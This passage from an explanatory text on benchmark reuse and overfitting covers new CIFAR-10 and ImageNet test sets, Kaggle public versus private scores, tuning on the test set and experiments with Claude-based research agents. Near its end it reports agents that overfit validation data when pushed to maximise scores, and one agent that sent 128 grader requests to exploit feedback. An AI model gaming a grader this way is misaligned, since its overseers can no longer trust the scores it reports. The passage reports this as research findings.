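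Sampling error is easy to limit, since with 10,000 new data points it is at most about 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Overfitting and a difference between the old and new populations are hard to tell apart, because nobody can observe either population. The cleanest solution is to split the data at random before anyone uses them and keep one portion hidden, so that both portions come from the same population. Where nobody did this, researchers can compare how much accuracy older and more recent models lose on fresh data. Developers have usually tuned recent models more heavily to the test set, so recent models should lose the most if overfitting caused the drop.

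### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test images for nearly ten years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks: 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

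Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
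| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The best models lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas growing overfitting would have made them lose the most. The models also ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test sets. On average, each percentage point gained on the original test set came with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images.

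A ratio above 1 doesn't settle the matter, because harder images can widen the differences between good models and so hide some overfitting. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that makes it possible to check. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and both lie on a bell-curve scale. If the new images are harder by the same amount v for every classifier, then

new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − v),

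where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 85.6% to 73.1% for random features gives v = 0.45. The formula then predicts 95.5% for the best model, exactly what it scored. Harder images alone can therefore account for the pattern, with no extra loss for the most heavily tuned models. On ImageNet, AlexNet's drop gives v = 0.31, and the formula predicts 73.7% for the best model, which scored 72.2%. That leaves room for perhaps a point of additional overfitting in the newer model, although sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty could also explain it.

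Recht and colleagues also showed that the choice of images can easily change the scores. They recorded how many workers agreed that each ImageNet candidate showed its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed incorrectly labelled images from all three.

| How the images were chosen | Average agreement among workers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
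| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The three sets differ by 14 points, which is more than the whole drop. But average agreement on the original images was 71%, almost the same as in the first set, so agreement alone doesn't explain why the first set was harder. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people checked the images.

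The comparison would also not reveal overfitting that raised every model's original score by the same amount. Detecting that would have required fresh images from exactly the same population.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come closer to this ideal. Kaggle usually divides the test data at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Entrants learn their private scores only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and her colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

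The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and were close to equal. With severe overfitting, public scores would have kept rising after private scores had levelled off.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so they also examined the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores. In a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples, these submissions' public scores were about 1 point higher than their private scores. For a model fixed in advance with an accuracy near 55%, as in this competition, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.24 points. The gap is therefore too large to be ordinary sampling error, but it is very small compared with the worst case, since the majority-vote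 attack could use that many submissions to raise a score on yes-or-no labels by about 20 points. In a speech recognition competition, the leaders' private scores were better than their public scores by a similar amount.

Roelofs and colleagues then calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as each one they observed. In the four competitions with the most submissions, unusually large gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among each team's first submission. Overfitting would produce this order, because a team has no feedback before its first submission. Some of the effect is probably selection, since the submissions with the highest public scores tend to be the lucky ones. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random division, although they all share one.

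Five of the 34 competitions had unusually large average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues traced three of them to small test sets, which had 300 to 500 public and private examples combined. One had only 90 public examples and 210 private ones, so even for a model fixed in advance with 90% accuracy, the difference between its public and private scores would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. In the other two competitions, the data weren't divided properly at random. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other put pieces of the same robot sensor recordings in both the public and private sets. In some competitions with other scoring rules, entrants knew which test data were public.

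Final rankings can change a lot even when scores hardly change. In a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, so overfitting is a likely cause. But rankings are also sensitive to chance when the leaders are close. *MS MARCO* (2021) found that the top entry on a search-engine benchmark's 5,793 public queries would be expected to rank third or fourth on 45 private ones. With so few private queries, we can't infer much about overfitting from that drop.

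### Tuning on the test set

Kaggle entrants have a reason to avoid overfitting because private scores decide the winner. Academic researchers often have no private test set. The official test labels for ImageNet and for GLUE, a collection of language tasks, are hidden, so many researchers both tune their models and report results on the public validation data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates scores.

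They used two image benchmarks, three GLUE tasks and eight types of model on each. In every run they did the following:

1. They divided the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
2. They trained the same type of model with 30 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings.
3. They picked the model with the best validation score and, separately, the model with the best test score.
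4. They compared the test scores of the two picks.

They trained 36,000 models, with 30 runs for each type of model on each benchmark. Because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, the model picked by validation score and the model picked by test score should be equally good on average. Any extra test score for the model picked by test score is an estimate of the overfitting gap.

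| Benchmark | Task | Test examples, about | Gain from tuning on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify pictures | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points |
| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 points |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 750 | 0.99–1.58 points |
| MNIST-1D | Recognise digits drawn as simple signals | 736 | 0.72–1.56 points |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 points |

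The gain depends heavily on the size of the test set. If all 30 settings were equally good and their errors unrelated, the best score would typically be about two standard errors too high, or 4.1 points on RTE and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. The average gains were 1.8 and 0.12 points, so test tuning produced less than half the inflation expected under those assumptions. Neither assumption holds, since some settings are better than others and models trained on the same data share many errors. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the validation set and tuning on the test set gave equal test scores in 48% of runs, nearly always because both led to the same model.

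Fregonara and colleagues also tested their selected CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. On these images, the models tuned on the test set lost the small advantage they had on the original test images. They averaged 86.12% accuracy, compared with 86.16% for the models tuned on the validation set.

Tuning on the test set changed the rankings substantially when only some models benefited from it. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one type of model on the test set and left its rivals tuned on the validation set, 18 of the 40 changed rank. When they tuned every model on the test set, only 2 did, each overtaking a neighbour that was almost equally accurate. The best model stayed the same on every benchmark. Test tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts, the kind of overfitting that the new ImageNet images could not reveal.

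They also point out that the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases. A gain that small can still matter, because repeating an experiment averages out the variation between runs but not the bias from test tuning, which always favours the model whose developer used the test set.

Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the study, which is that random search barely adapts. The computer draws the 30 settings without looking at any score, and the test set influences only the final choice. The union bound covers this case completely, with a margin of 8.3 points for 30 models on 509 examples. A developer who studied each score before choosing the next setting might overfit more. The experiment measures the effect of picking the best model from a list, so it provides little evidence about the effect of redesigning a model in response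 to its scores.

Overfitting during hyperparameter tuning was common but usually mild, according to a large reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and others (2025) that Bertran and colleagues summarise. Occasionally it was bad enough that the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default ones.

### AI agents that do research

AI agents let researchers study longer and more adaptive searches, because they can record everything an agent does and start again with a new one. Bertran and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight tasks, including predicting income, classifying images and training a small language model. In each task, an agent changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers also scored the models on a separate holdout set, but never showed the agent those scores. The validation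 and holdout scores stayed close throughout all eight tasks.

Bertran and colleagues suspected that the agents avoided overfitting because their successful strategies were simple. They tested this by trying to pass each strategy on in very few words:

1. Each time the agent set a new record, a second agent read its notes and code and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
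2. A third agent received only this summary, the training data and some basic code. It had no access to the validation set.
3. The third agent trained its own model, and the researchers compared its validation score with the original.

At 38 of 41 records, the third agent came within 5% of the first agent's score or beat it. It should have done worse if that score had depended on peculiarities of the validation set. Agents that received no summary did only about as well as the first agent's earliest model. One strategy for training a language model involved about 30 non-default choices, but it still worked when the summary had only 16 tokens. With 8 tokens, performance fell sharply.

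On all eight tasks, agents that received only "improved" or "not improved" (the one-bit feedback described earlier) did as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores of the record-setting models differed by at most 1.9 percentage points.

The agents could overfit under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues told some of them to maximise validation performance above all else and gave them the validation examples with their labels. They also made several tasks easier to overfit, for example by using only 200 validation images for CIFAR-10. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. A third agent working from a 128-token summary reproduced none of these 38 results. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so failing to reproduce a result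 was a useful warning of overfitting but did not prove it.

The agents in these runs had a stronger incentive to overfit than those in the earlier runs, and they also had the labels, which they used as training data. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show what an agent with the same incentive would do if it saw only scores. An agent described earlier sent 128 requests to a grader while tuning its decision thresholds, so some agents do exploit scores when they can.

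The good results could also hide overfitting from earlier research. For CIFAR-10 and several other tasks, Bertran and colleagues split the benchmark's standard test data in half to make their validation and holdout sets. Researchers had already used those data for years, and Claude has probably learned which methods scored well on them. Any overfitting from that work would raise scores on both halves, so comparing the halves can't detect it.

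### Why ordinary reuse causes so little overfitting

Researchers have offered several mutually compatible explanations for these results, and each suggests conditions under which reusing a benchmark would be riskier.

Many models make similar mistakes, which leaves fewer separate errors to exploit. Mania and colleagues found that image classifiers become more alike as they become more accurate, so overfitting to a benchmark can get harder over time. They left open whether this holds for other kinds of tasks. A developer who combined very different models, as the majority-vote attacker does, would lose this protection against overfitting.

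Having many classes also helps to limit overfitting. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer, while a wrong guess about an ImageNet picture leaves 999 possible classes. Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt (2019) proved that extra classes can reduce the bias an attacker can create by reusing a test set. This may help to explain the results on ImageNet, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many Kaggle competitions and some of the tasks that Bertran and colleagues used have only two classes.

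People may also make little use of feedback, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt (2019) studied analysts who give more weight to recent results or who stay close to their starting point. Such analysts can cause less overfitting than a worst-case attacker. The majority-vote attack, for instance, weights its oldest and newest scores equally.

The experiment with one-bit feedback supports this explanation, because agents that saw full scores gained nothing from the extra detail. But an automated search can use every score, and Allouah and Duchi showed that the protection is even weaker for benchmarks with several criteria.

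Finally, successful methods may be easy to describe. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang (2021) proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description an expert would need to reproduce a model. The expert knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. There are few short descriptions, so the union bound can cover all the models they describe.

Suppose a recipe consists of 30 choices with 10 options each. That allows 10³⁰ recipes, but with 50,000 test images the union bound gives a margin of only 2.7 percentage points. The true length of a description is hard to determine, however, because an expert's background knowledge may already reflect the test set. For the 32-token summaries by Bertran and colleagues, simple counting gives a margin of about 19 points with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, which is too wide to be useful. They argue that this count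 is far too pessimistic, since most strings of tokens would never be sensible summaries, but finding a better way to count remains an open problem.

Recht and colleagues could not tell from their experiments whether limited feedback or a limited range of models was the better explanation. The agent experiments add evidence for short descriptions and limited use of feedback, but don't show how much each contributed.

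### Where reuse causes more harm

The measured gaps are small mainly when the test set is large. On a test set of a few hundred examples, picking the best of 30 settings can inflate the score by 2 or 3 points, which is often more than the difference between competing methods.

An inflated score also does more damage when some competitors have more opportunity to inflate theirs than others. Fregonara and colleagues describe an audit by Ihor Koleiev and others (2026) of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. The auditors deliberately tuned a single model on the test data, and it reached the top ranks.

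Language model leaderboards have a related problem. Allouah and Duchi, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), warn that high commercial stakes give developers an incentive to game the rankings. One way is selective submission, in which a developer privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and a leaderboard tests each on 1,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 2.7 points too high. If the company publishes only that score, a rival that submits a single model could be 2 points better and still rank lower. This can happen even if the company never adapts its models to feedback, and readers who see only the published score can't correct for the other 19. If every developer tested 20 versions, the scores would all be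 too high, but the ranking would be less distorted. To address the problem, the leaderboard could publish every score or retest the chosen version on new questions.

Long automated searches create more opportunities for error. In the 200-round experiments by Sun and colleagues, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by some rules were false improvements, though the final classifiers were still good.
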